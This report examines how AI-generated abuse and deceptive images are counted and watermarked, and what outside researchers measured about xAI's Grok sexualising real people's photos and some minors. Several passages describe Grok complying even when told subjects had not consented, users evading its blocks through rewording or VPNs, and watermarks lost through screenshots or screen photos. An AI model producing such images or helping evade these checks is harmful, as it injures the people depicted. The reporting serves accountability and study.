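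### Counting AI-generated abuse images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and works to have them removed, wants developers to test models thoroughly before release. In the first half of 2026, it found 6,310 AI-generated images that count as child sexual abuse material under British law, according to Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*. That was about 40% more than in the whole of 2025. At that rate, the 2026 total would be about 2.8 times that of 2025.

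The increase is large enough to be worrying, but it doesn't measure how much abuse material exists. ROOST points out that figures from the IWF, NCMEC and other hotlines reflect detection and reporting. If more companies start using OpenAI's free classifier, the number of reports may rise even if the amount of abuse does not. The figures could also be too low, because analysts may mistake the most realistic AI images for photographs, and pictures that people share only in private messages may never reach a hotline.

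Surveys can reach some of those private cases. In a survey that Thorn published, one in eight teenagers personally knew someone who had been the target of deepfake nudes, and one in 17 had been a target themselves. Among the young people who admitted making such images, 70% had downloaded the app they used from their device's app store. Thorn asked about experiences instead of counting files, so its results can't be added to or directly compared with the IWF's.

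Neither kind of figure can measure how safe ChatGPT, Gemini or any other single product is. An image found online often carries no reliable record of what made it. It may come from an open-weight model that someone retrained at home, a consumer app whose checks failed, or several tools used together. One person with a retrained model could also produce thousands of images and raise the total sharply, even if the big companies' products stayed the same.

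A developer could measure how often its generator produces sexual images of children in actual use by grading a sample of customers' pictures, as it could for other forbidden content. The developer would have to report any abuse images it found to NCMEC, but nobody would have to create new ones for the test.

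## Marking images as AI-generated

Investigators who find an abuse image online often can't tell which product made it. Developers try to make images from their own products traceable by adding a signed record to the file and an invisible watermark to the picture. The record holds more information, but the watermark is harder to lose by accident.

### The signed record

C2PA metadata is named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group behind the standard. Camera makers and news organisations also use it to show where real photographs came from. According to OpenAI, the record can include which tool made a file and when. It can also list later edits.

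When a generator finishes an image, the developer's software writes this record, calculates a cryptographic hash of the image, and signs both with a private key that only the developer holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and a certificate confirms whose key it is. If someone alters the image but leaves the old record attached, the hashes no longer match and the check fails.

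This metadata is more accurately called tamper-evident than tamperproof, the word used in a Washington Post article copied in the AI Incident Database. Its signature reveals changes to the record but can't stop the record from being lost. The record is stored beside the pixels, so an app that saves the picture as a new file may copy only the pixels. Many platforms drop the record on upload. A screenshot also loses it, because the phone makes a new file from what is on the screen. A picture without a record may therefore be a real photograph or an AI image that someone has shared a few times.

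### The invisible watermark

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind built its watermark. One neural network, the encoder, makes small changes throughout a finished picture. Another, the decoder, checks an image for the pattern these changes leave. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, it can mark the output of any image model.

Google trained the two networks together. If f is the encoder, g the decoder and x an image, training minimises the average of

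ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1)

while keeping

d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here τ is a random alteration, such as cropping or compression, and ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalises the decoder for missing a marked image and the second for flagging an unmarked one. The distance d measures how different the marked image looks from the original, and ε is the largest difference allowed. A larger ε would make the mark easier for the decoder to detect but more visible.

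The watermark can also carry a short message, or payload. The version that Google offers to partners holds 136 bits, enough to distinguish between companies that use the same system. A longer payload is harder to recover from an altered picture.

The decoder gives each picture a score, and Google treats the decision as a statistical test. The starting assumption is that the picture has no watermark. Google compares its score with those of n pictures known to be unmarked and calculates

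p(x) = (1 + number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1)

Suppose n is 9,999 and four of the unmarked pictures score as high as the new one. Then p is 5/10,000, or 0.05%. If the threshold is 0.1%, p falls below it and the decoder reports a watermark. As long as new pictures resemble the comparison set, the decoder will wrongly flag at most 0.1% of unmarked pictures.

A false alarm rate of 0.1% is too high for a large platform. If a platform checks a billion pictures and 10 million of them are marked, the other 990 million will produce 990,000 false alarms. Even if the decoder finds nearly all the marked pictures, about one in eleven of the pictures it flags will be unmarked. A threshold of one in a million would cut the false alarms to about 990, but the decoder would miss more of the marked pictures. Google would also need at least 999,999 unmarked pictures for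 comparison, because p can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of comparison pictures. Gowal and colleagues use 0.1% to compare watermarks, so Google's products may well use a stricter threshold.

### Who uses which marks

OpenAI released Images 2.0 in April 2026 with its own watermark, then switched to Google's SynthID. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Gets Serious About Detecting Fake Images* (2026) dates the announcement of the switch to May, several months before Images 2.5. Pictures from ChatGPT, Codex and the API now get both SynthID and C2PA metadata. OpenAI adds a visible mark only if the user asks for one in the prompt.

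Apple adopted the SynthID watermark for the new Image Playground in iOS 27. According to PetaPixel's *Apple's All-New Image Playground Promises More Than Cartoons* (2026), Apple also puts the watermark on real photographs that people edit with its AI tools. A holiday photo with one stranger removed can therefore carry the same watermark as a fully generated image. C2PA metadata can show the difference better because it can list the edits.

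Google combines SynthID with C2PA metadata in its own products. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) also names NVIDIA, Kakao and ElevenLabs as SynthID partners.

Meta's AI tools put an "AI-generated" tag in ordinary photo metadata instead of using a C2PA record, according to *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* by the IPTC, the standards body that maintains the tag. For its newer generator, Muse Image, Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal, according to the European Broadcasting Union, or EBU (2026).

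Less is known about the marks that xAI and Midjourney use. As of 18 November, the 103 signatories to the marking section of the EU's code of practice included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Black Forest Labs, but not xAI, Midjourney or Apple (European Commission, 2026). Signing is voluntary, and a company can mark its images without signing.

### How well the marks survive

Google tested the partner version of SynthID on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of alteration, including crops, rotations, filters and compression. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the decoder found 99.98% of the marks with alterations of random strength and 99.72% at the most severe settings. The best rival, an open model from Meta, scored 90.6% and 83.4%. SynthID's weakest result was 98.1%, for severe combinations of alterations.

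These are excellent results, but Google chose the alterations and had trained the system to withstand a wide range of them. In one case the EBU found, Google's detector failed to recognise a photo of a screen showing a Google AI image. The EBU also cites a July 2026 Reuters finding that Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after cropping. Neither finding includes a failure rate, but people photograph screens and crop images every day.

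*AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, from Indicator, a publication about online deception, reports a broader test from August 2026. Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Midjourney and xAI. Seven did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the test images from the company's own generator. The EBU describes public detectors from Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok. If these are four of the six Indicator found, only two of the other nine companies, which include xAI and Midjourney, had one.

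When a detector finds nothing, users learn very little. OpenAI says a picture may still have come from its tools if it predates the marks, came from an unsupported product or lost its marks later. Google and OpenAI both use SynthID, but according to the EBU each company's tool recognises only its own images. Someone with a suspicious picture may therefore have to upload it to several websites.

### How often platforms show a label

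Few people will check for themselves whether a picture is AI-generated. According to Raisinghani, people used the SynthID check in the Gemini app more than 20 million times in about its first three months, far fewer than the number of images the app was making in a single day by August. Most viewers will find out only if the platform showing the picture adds a label.

In October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms, which labeled only 169 of them, about a third. In *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, published in March 2026, Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 new images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools.

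| Platform | Share of AI posts labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Many remaining failures occurred because platforms did not read every kind of metadata. LinkedIn read C2PA records but not Meta's tag, so it labelled everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta. Pinterest read Meta's tag and OpenAI's C2PA records, but not the more complex records that Google used. LinkedIn and Pinterest could therefore each recognise marks from two of the three companies, which would explain their 67% scores. Instagram appeared to read only Meta's tag.

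The IPTC recommends that generators write both kinds of metadata, which would be an easy improvement. The test does not measure how well watermarks survive, because a platform can fail to label a picture even when its watermark is intact.

A label may also have little effect on what people do. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* reports a 2025 experiment in which 105 people saw AI-generated images with basic, moderate or detailed labels. They considered the more detailed labels more transparent but engaged with the images just as much whichever label they saw. The experiment compared labels with one another, so it doesn't show that labelling an image has no effect.

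### The legal duties

Developers long added marks voluntarily. The European Union and California now require them, under laws separate from those on training data.

| Date | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | New generators must mark their output; professional users must label deepfakes | Generators with more than a million monthly users must add a hidden mark, offer a visible one and provide a free detector |
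| 2 December 2026 | Generators released before August must also mark their output | |
| 1 January 2027 | | Large platforms must look for standard provenance data |
| 2 February 2027 | Signatories to the code must make their detectors work together | |
| 1 January 2028 | | New cameras and phones must offer a hidden mark |

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires marks that computers can read and that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, according to *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (Hamit, 2026). People who use AI for purely personal purposes do not have to label what they post.

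The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out one way to comply. For images, signatories must currently use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single method meets all four requirements. Together, their marks and detectors should withstand screenshots, cropping, printing and scanning, and filming a screen. Signatories must also provide a free detector and delete uploaded pictures immediately after checking them.

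The code calls for low error rates but does not set a maximum. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies can rely on their own tests, which regulators may review. A company could therefore report a score like Google's 99.7% for alterations it chose itself, which outsiders would have trouble comparing with a rival's score.

Companies can make their detectors work together by joining a shared detector, adding a public marker that shows which detector to use, or accepting queries in a common format. Any of these would spare users from guessing which company made a picture.

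California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI disclosure rules become operative* (2026) describes the duties now in force for developers. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* gives the penalty as $5,000 per violation and notes that websites hosting generative AI systems may not distribute systems that break the rules.

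The duty for platforms could help most with the failures that Indicator found. *California Assembly Bill 853* requires platforms to look for provenance data that follows widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. C2PA metadata should qualify, but a proprietary watermark such as SynthID may not. If it doesn't, a picture that lost its metadata before upload could remain unlabelled even though its watermark was intact.

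### What a mark can and cannot do

A mark can show that a picture of an explosion came from ChatGPT, which may stop a journalist from publishing it as news. Investigators can also use the mark to identify which company to contact. OpenAI's checker does not reveal who made a picture or why, and it can't confirm that the picture is accurate or shown in context.

Marks are much less useful against people who choose their tools carefully. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* points out that OpenAI's marks don't help identify images from other generators, and that many of those generators' makers have little reason to add marks. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can also decide whether to add a mark. If most ordinary AI pictures have labels, viewers may trust unlabelled pictures more, including the most deceptive fakes.

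A forged watermark can also do harm, since someone could use it to dismiss a real photograph as AI-generated. Gowal and colleagues list forgery among the attacks they defend against for this reason. They suggest also comparing suspicious pictures with stored fingerprints of images that the generator made.

A label addresses only a small part of the harm from non-consensual intimate images. If a student makes a nude picture of a classmate and sends it round the school, everyone may already know it is fake. The classmate is still humiliated, and people can still use the picture to harass or threaten her. A watermark might help her show which product made it, so the company could investigate the account, but by then others will have seen it.

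EU law now regulates what image generators can produce, in addition to requiring marks on their output. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that since 2 December companies may not sell a system that foreseeably produces realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, unless it has adequate safeguards against this. Marking the images as AI-generated does not satisfy that rule.

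## Grok: what outside researchers measured

At the turn of 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make huge numbers of sexualised images, many of them altered photographs of real women. Grok posted the images publicly on the social network X, so outsiders could sample them. The company was called xAI during most of these events and is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence.

### The product as released

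People could use Grok through a phone app, a website or the @grok account on X. On X, anyone could reply to a stranger's photo, tag @grok and type "put her in a bikini". Grok then posted the altered picture in the same public conversation. With most other generators, a user would have to find and upload the photo, then publish the result themselves. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) found that 97.5% of replies mentioning @grok came from someone other than the author of the original post. That figure includes ordinary questions as well as requests for images.

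xAI had added a "spicy mode", which could produce full nudity, to its website in August 2025, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). In December it opened image generation and editing to all users, according to a Virginia lawsuit that Rankin described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (2026).

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, tested Grok with accounts representing 13- to 17-year-olds for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). The website did not ask for an age, and the app accepted whatever age a user entered. A child who entered their real age got a restricted version with a Kids Mode, but the image generator still produced sexualised pictures in that mode.

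xAI had disclosed little about the generator's training data, and was suing California over its disclosure law. It was more open than OpenAI, Google or Apple about its language model's hidden instructions. According to the Virginia lawsuit, the published instructions told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was under age.

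The European Union's Digital Services Act requires X, as a very large platform, to assess the risks of its service every year. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), none of X's three reports assessed Grok, and one classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

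### Counting the images

Demand rose sharply after 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controls both X and xAI, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), found that Grok posted 311,762 images on X in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after.

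AI Forensics, a European non-profit, published the first large study on 5 January. Bouchaud, who carried it out, collected 50,000 posts mentioning @grok and 20,000 images that Grok had made, all from 25 December to 1 January and with no filter for content. A language model from the French company Mistral sorted the posts and found that at least a quarter asked for an image. (The organisation's later policy brief wrongly describes all 50,000 as image requests.)

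Bouchaud then used a small version of Google's Gemini to classify each image by whether it showed a person, the person's apparent age and gender, whether they wore minimal attire such as underwear or a bikini, and whether they were a public figure. People in minimal attire appeared in 53% of the images, and 81% of these images were of women. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and got similar proportions. A check of that size could miss an error of up to about ten percentage points, but the share of images showing people in minimal attire would still be very large.

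The study also found that 2% of the images, or about 400, showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. This figure relies on an AI model's estimate of age, and it includes 18-year-olds, who are adults, and people in any clothing. Bouchaud reviewed these images by hand and found that 30, or 0.15% of the full sample, showed girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young.

Most of these requests were blunt. One user asked Grok to replace a Nazi-era flag with the flag of Islamic State, a request that a basic prompt check should have caught. Bouchaud took such prompts as evidence that xAI was not filtering requests adequately.

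The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, made the most widely quoted estimate of how many sexualised images Grok posted. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days, and an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised. The same share of all 4.6 million would be about 3 million images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results.

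CCDH's definition of a sexualized image matters far more to this estimate than sampling error. With a random sample this large, chance would move the estimate by only about 30,000 images in either direction. According to Conger and colleagues, CCDH counted images of people in sexual positions, people covered in fluid meant to look sexual, and people in revealing clothing, including swimwear, so an ordinary beach picture could count. The estimate also doesn't measure how many of the images depicted real people who had not consented.

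CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and if 20 of the 101 images actually showed adults, the estimate would fall by about 4,600. Vergnolle overstates the evidence in writing that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 CSAM images, because the figure is a central estimate rather than a minimum, and an image that meets CCDH's definition may not meet the legal one.

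Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its hate speech research (a court dismissed the case), so an estimate from another source is useful. The New York Times used one AI model to find women in 525,000 Grok images and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand.

| Study | Dates of images | Images analysed | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% |
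| CCDH | From 29 December, over 11 days | 20,000 | Sexualised men, women and children | 65% |
| New York Times | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised women | At least 41% |

The results are closer than they appear in the last column. If 81% of AI Forensics' minimal-attire images were of women, women in minimal attire made up about 43% of its sample, close to the 41% in the New York Times. The newspaper's share equals 1.8 million images in nine days. Because the studies used different definitions and models, one faulty classifier is unlikely to have produced the whole result.

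The researchers counted only finished images, so these shares don't measure how often Grok's safeguards failed. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many forbidden requests people made and how many Grok refused. The samples also leave out pictures made in private and may leave out posts that had already been deleted.

Researchers could measure even this much only because the images were public. They cannot draw a random sample of the pictures people make in ChatGPT or in Grok's own app. In *Sexualized images on X*, the German organisation AlgorithmWatch complained that X had actively blocked its research. In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to give eligible researchers free access to public data and to stop prohibiting them from collecting it automatically, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*.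 X has six months to carry out the plan.

### What the changes on X achieved

On 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), X limited @grok's image generation to paying users. According to AI Forensics, verified users had made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users continued at the same rate, the total would have fallen by 78%. But a paywall doesn't make the remaining requests safer, and Virginia argues in its lawsuit that this one simply made the images profitable.

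By 13 and 14 January, fewer than 10% of the images in AI Forensics' sample showed people in minimal attire. By a rough calculation, combining that share with a 78% fall in volume would mean about 96% fewer such images than in late December. This suggests that the company could quickly reduce the number of these images on X once it decided to act.

It is less clear which change brought the share down. X announced its main block around 14 January, when AI Forensics was already collecting its second sample. xAI may have introduced the block before announcing it, or used other filters first. Paying users may also have requested different images, especially while governments and journalists were watching.

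The Decoder's *Elon Musk’s xAI finally blocks nude image generation following pressure from regulators* reports that X's new rules stopped all users from editing images of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, reserved image generation for subscribers, and blocked the creation of images of real people in underwear or similar clothing in countries where such images are illegal. Conger and colleagues found that @grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The block seems to have targeted particular garments rather than the underlying problem of undressing people without their consent.

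### The app and the website

These restrictions applied to the public version of Grok on X, but not to the private chat window inside X or to Grok's app and website. A male reporter from The Verge uploaded photos of himself and asked Grok to remove his clothes. Grok did so for free in all three places, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. The website did not require an account.

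AI Forensics also examined 2,000 users' conversations with Grok. Nearly all of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, and it was far more explicit than the pictures on X. Some of it showed people who might have been minors, and AI Forensics reported that material to the French authorities. The policy brief does not explain how AI Forensics selected the conversations, so this result can't be compared with the figure of less than 10% on X.

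Reuters ran the most systematic test of how Grok responded to requests. In Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok fully clothed photos of themselves and one another. They asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the detailed results:

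| Test | Prompts | Sexualised images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27 and 28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the images would be used to degrade the person. The lower rate in the second test may reflect a change to Grok, but chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. Reuters could not determine the cause.

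When Grok did not produce the picture, the reason was often unclear. Across both tests, it described a request as inappropriate only seven times. In other cases it gave an error message, did not respond or drew a different, apparently invented person.

Given the same or nearly identical prompts, ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused them all. These were easy cases because many of the prompts stated that the person depicted objected, so the result does not show how the rivals would handle requests whose purpose was hidden. It does show that other companies had already found a way to block such explicit cases, which Grok was failing to do. Reuters did not ask for full nudity, so its test did not cover those requests.

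Common Sense Media also found that users could still get revealing deepfakes from a free account relatively easily after the January block, by choosing less obvious wording or using a VPN to appear to be in a country where the block did not apply. The organisation gave no success rate and did not try sophisticated attacks, which it thought most teenagers could not carry out.

Common Sense Media found that the Grok app was more permissive than the @grok account on nudity, but less permissive on stereotypes, abuse and conspiracy theories. xAI was presumably using much the same models in both places, with different instructions and checks.

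### Later checks

Journalists kept finding sexualised images after the first months. In April, NBC News found dozens of AI-generated sexualised images of real women that users had posted to X over the previous month. In June, WIRED looked at hundreds of public links to images and videos made with Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video tool. Dozens led to sexualised content, some of it made without the subject's consent, according to Social Media Today. xAI removed the items after WIRED contacted it, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

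These reviews show that the safeguards still failed, but not how often. Neither used a random sample of Grok's output, so they can't show whether the share on X has stayed below 10% since January.

The rules for the standalone service have since become stricter, at least in Britain. In October, the communications regulator Ofcom said the company had restricted images of real people in revealing clothing soon after the investigation began in January. That appears to conflict with Reuters' results from late January, unless the restriction came later or worked badly. The company has also stopped people with British internet addresses from making or viewing pornographic images with standalone Grok. Ofcom is monitoring these measures but has not published test results.

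### xAI's replies

Some early reports quoted an apology from Grok for an image of two young girls. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"* (2026) reported that a user had prompted the chatbot to write it and that xAI had made no statement. A chatbot's account of its own failure is not evidence of what went wrong or what the company intends to do.

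On 3 January, Musk wrote that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. X later promised "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. When Reuters sent xAI detailed questions about its test results, the company repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies."

Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reports that in July xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children. In a November statement that Rankin quotes, the company again blamed "bad actors" who had found ways to misuse the tool, and said it had acted promptly to tighten protections.

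Users chose to make these images, and some traded prompts designed to get around the later limits, but AI Forensics found that simple requests were enough in December. Sexual misuse of a tool that edits strangers' photos was easy to foresee, and xAI's competitors had planned for it.

### Investigations and lawsuits

Regulators have found it easier to act against X than against the separate Grok service. Ofcom opened its investigation of X on 12 January but could not examine images made in standalone Grok, because of gaps in how Britain's Online Safety Act covers chatbots. By October it had gathered evidence and was deciding whether X had met its duties. If it has reasonable grounds to think X did not, it will issue provisional findings and X can respond. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue.

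The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January. It is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform and sent the Commission a risk report beforehand, according to Social Media Today's *EU Launches New Investigation Into X Over Grok-Generated Images*. The case was still open in early December. AI Forensics warned in January that the Digital Services Act did not cover Grok's website and apps, so pressure on X could leave the same capabilities available there. The EU's new ban on systems that foreseeably produce such images should narrow that gap because it applies to the AI system itself.

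In March, a Dutch court ruled against both the developer and the platform, barring Grok from creating child sexual abuse material or nude images of people without their consent. Violations carry penalties of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million for each company. Sostav's *Голландский суд запретил Grok «раздевать» людей без их согласия* reports that the court relied partly on data-protection law and found that users could get around the company's filters.

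The French case is criminal and covers more than images. In May, Paris prosecutors asked investigating judges to place xAI, X, Musk and X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The suspected offences include complicity in distributing child sexual abuse images and denial of crimes against humanity. Prosecutors have also suggested that the companies may have deliberately stirred up the deepfake controversy to raise their value, according to NDTV's *French Prosecutors Seek Charges Against Elon Musk's X Over Child Abuse Content*. Musk and Yaccarino did not attend voluntary interviews in April, and the US Department of Justice has reportedly declined to help the French, according to Biometric Update's *French prosecutors open probe into X, xAI over deepfakes*.

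California's attorney general ordered X and xAI in January to stop generating non-consensual explicit images, and 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI about its safeguards. Private plaintiffs have filed class actions. Vergnolle also cites an accusation that xAI trained Grok on child sexual abuse material, but outsiders cannot check this claim.

On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under consumer protection laws. Virginia seeks $2,500 for each wilful violation and argues that X's January statements about blocking edits of real people were misleading, because users could still make the images in the app and on the website. The difference between Grok's products is therefore part of the legal case. Both lawsuits draw heavily on journalists' investigations, so the companies' lawyers may well question how reporters worded their prompts and which version of Grok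 they tested.

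## Independent tests and transparency rankings

Outsiders can sample the pictures that customers make with Grok on X, but not those made with most other image generators. For those, they have to rely on the developer's documents or make test pictures themselves, and how much they can learn depends on their access.

| Access | What outsiders can establish | What they can't establish |
|---|---|---|
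| Public documents | What a developer discloses and whether its statements agree with one another | Whether the safeguards work |
| Ordinary account | What a customer could get from the product on the day of the test | How often customers get it, or which safeguard failed |
| Developer interface | Failure rates over many prompts, at known settings | How the consumer app behaves, if its checks differ |
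| Privileged access | How much each safeguard contributes, and how people use the product | Anything the developer won't let the testers examine or publish |

A developer gives privileged access when it lets outsiders test an unreleased model, switch off some of the checks or see records of real use. The vetted testers who attacked OpenAI's generator before its 2025 launch had this kind of access, as did Cinder when it tested successive versions of FLUX.2. In both cases, the developer chose the testers and decided which results to publish.

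One forbidden picture made with an ordinary account proves that the safeguards can fail. But if a tester tries 100 prompts and gets no forbidden pictures, the true failure rate on such prompts could still be about 3%. Test results also go out of date and may not hold for another version of the same product, as AI Forensics found with Grok.

### How the Transparency Index scores developers

The best-known ranking of developers' disclosures is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities have compiled since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions worth one point each. Of the 100 questions, 34 cover the resources behind the model, such as training data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its test results, and 36 cover how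 people use it and how the company enforces its rules. A company earns one of the points, for example, by disclosing the name of its web crawler and how websites can opt out.

Seven companies submitted answers. For the other six, the researchers searched for public information, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then correct or add to the answers, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

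At least eight of the 13 companies make image models. The last five columns below show the share of questions in each group on which each company earned a point.

| Developer | Model scored | Total out of 100 | Data sources | Data size and content | Basic facts about the model | Risks | Safeguards in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 33% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
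| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | 17% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | 8% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | 17% | 20% | 75% | 20% | 20% |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | 33% | 20% | 75% | 20% | 0% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | 17% | 20% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Midjourney's score is for an image model, but the others are for language models, so OpenAI's 35 points reveal little about what it discloses for ChatGPT Images. Apple, Adobe and Microsoft declined to take part, and Stability AI did not reply. One company that declined told the researchers it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

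The eight companies most often missed points for not disclosing basic facts. Five of them earned nothing for disclosing the size and content of their training data, or for facts such as the model's size and architecture. The other three disclosed how much data they used but not what it contained. None of the eight named its licensed data sources. Only OpenAI published both the results of risk tests at launch and a measurement of how well its safeguards worked. None of the 13 companies published enough for outsiders to repeat its tests of safeguards.

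xAI and Midjourney scored so low partly because they did not submit answers. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as much on average as those that did not. When Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six items that any outsider could have found, the gap was much smaller, 4.6 points against 3.5. But non-participation does not explain everything. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney shared no information about their training data, their models' risks or their efforts to reduce those risks. Midjourney has since published the training-data summaries that California and the EU require, so its zeros for data may be out of date.

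The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The 2025 edition was apparently still the latest in October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) covered the fall. Much of the fall may reflect a harder test, since 55 of the 100 questions were new and only nine had stayed the same. But some companies did become more secretive. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. It had also described how it used reviewers, warnings and suspensions to enforce its rules, but the card for its o3 model contained little more on the subject than a line about refusing to call the image generator.

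The Index measures disclosure and not safety. A company could earn full marks for its risk tests by publishing terrible results.

### False news and election images

Some independent tests of the products have produced results that look very different from the developers' own. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested OpenAI's new image generator before the US midterm elections. According to NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox*, published in October 2026, the generator made pictures supporting false claims about candidates in 80% of cases.

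OpenAI reported that in its September test of Images 2.5, fewer than 1% of political prompts led to an unsafe picture getting through. NewsGuard looked for pictures that spread a false claim, while OpenAI looked for pictures that broke its rules, which allow many images of public figures. But OpenAI's rules also forbid convincing political deepfakes, so the difference in definitions probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the two results.

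OpenAI's grader may explain more of it. OpenAI wrote all its political prompts to draw out forbidden pictures, yet the grader judged that about 90% of them produced a safe picture. The checks blocked most of the rest. OpenAI's low failure rate therefore depends almost entirely on whether the grader was right about that 90%. A picture of a candidate shaking hands with a banker looks harmless, so a grader may pass it even if the meeting never happened. If the grader was wrong about even one in ten of the pictures it judged safe, the true failure rate would be about 9%.

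In early December, NewsGuard published another test, *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes*, in which ChatGPT's new generator readily made fake front pages of real newspapers, with false stories about European leaders. Older generators would have garbled the headlines.

The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, has better evidence about how safeguards are changing. In October, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) repeated disinformation tests that the Center had run on six image generators in the spring. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* reports that only one company had made real safety improvements. Because the tests were the same, harder prompts can't explain the lack of progress, as they might when OpenAI changes its test between system cards.

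### Fake identity documents

AI or Not, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-generated content, asked 16 image models for fake passports, driving licences and national identity cards. According to the company's *92% of Leading AI Image Generation Models Generate Fake Government IDs* (2026), 69 of 75 attempts produced one. The title misstates this result, because 92% is the share of attempts, not of models. The test averaged fewer than five attempts per model, which is too few to rank the models reliably.

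The 69 successes include documents of any quality. Five models, including those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, made adult identity documents that AI or Not thought could fool a human reviewer. All 16 models produced some kind of identity document once the testers reworded the request.

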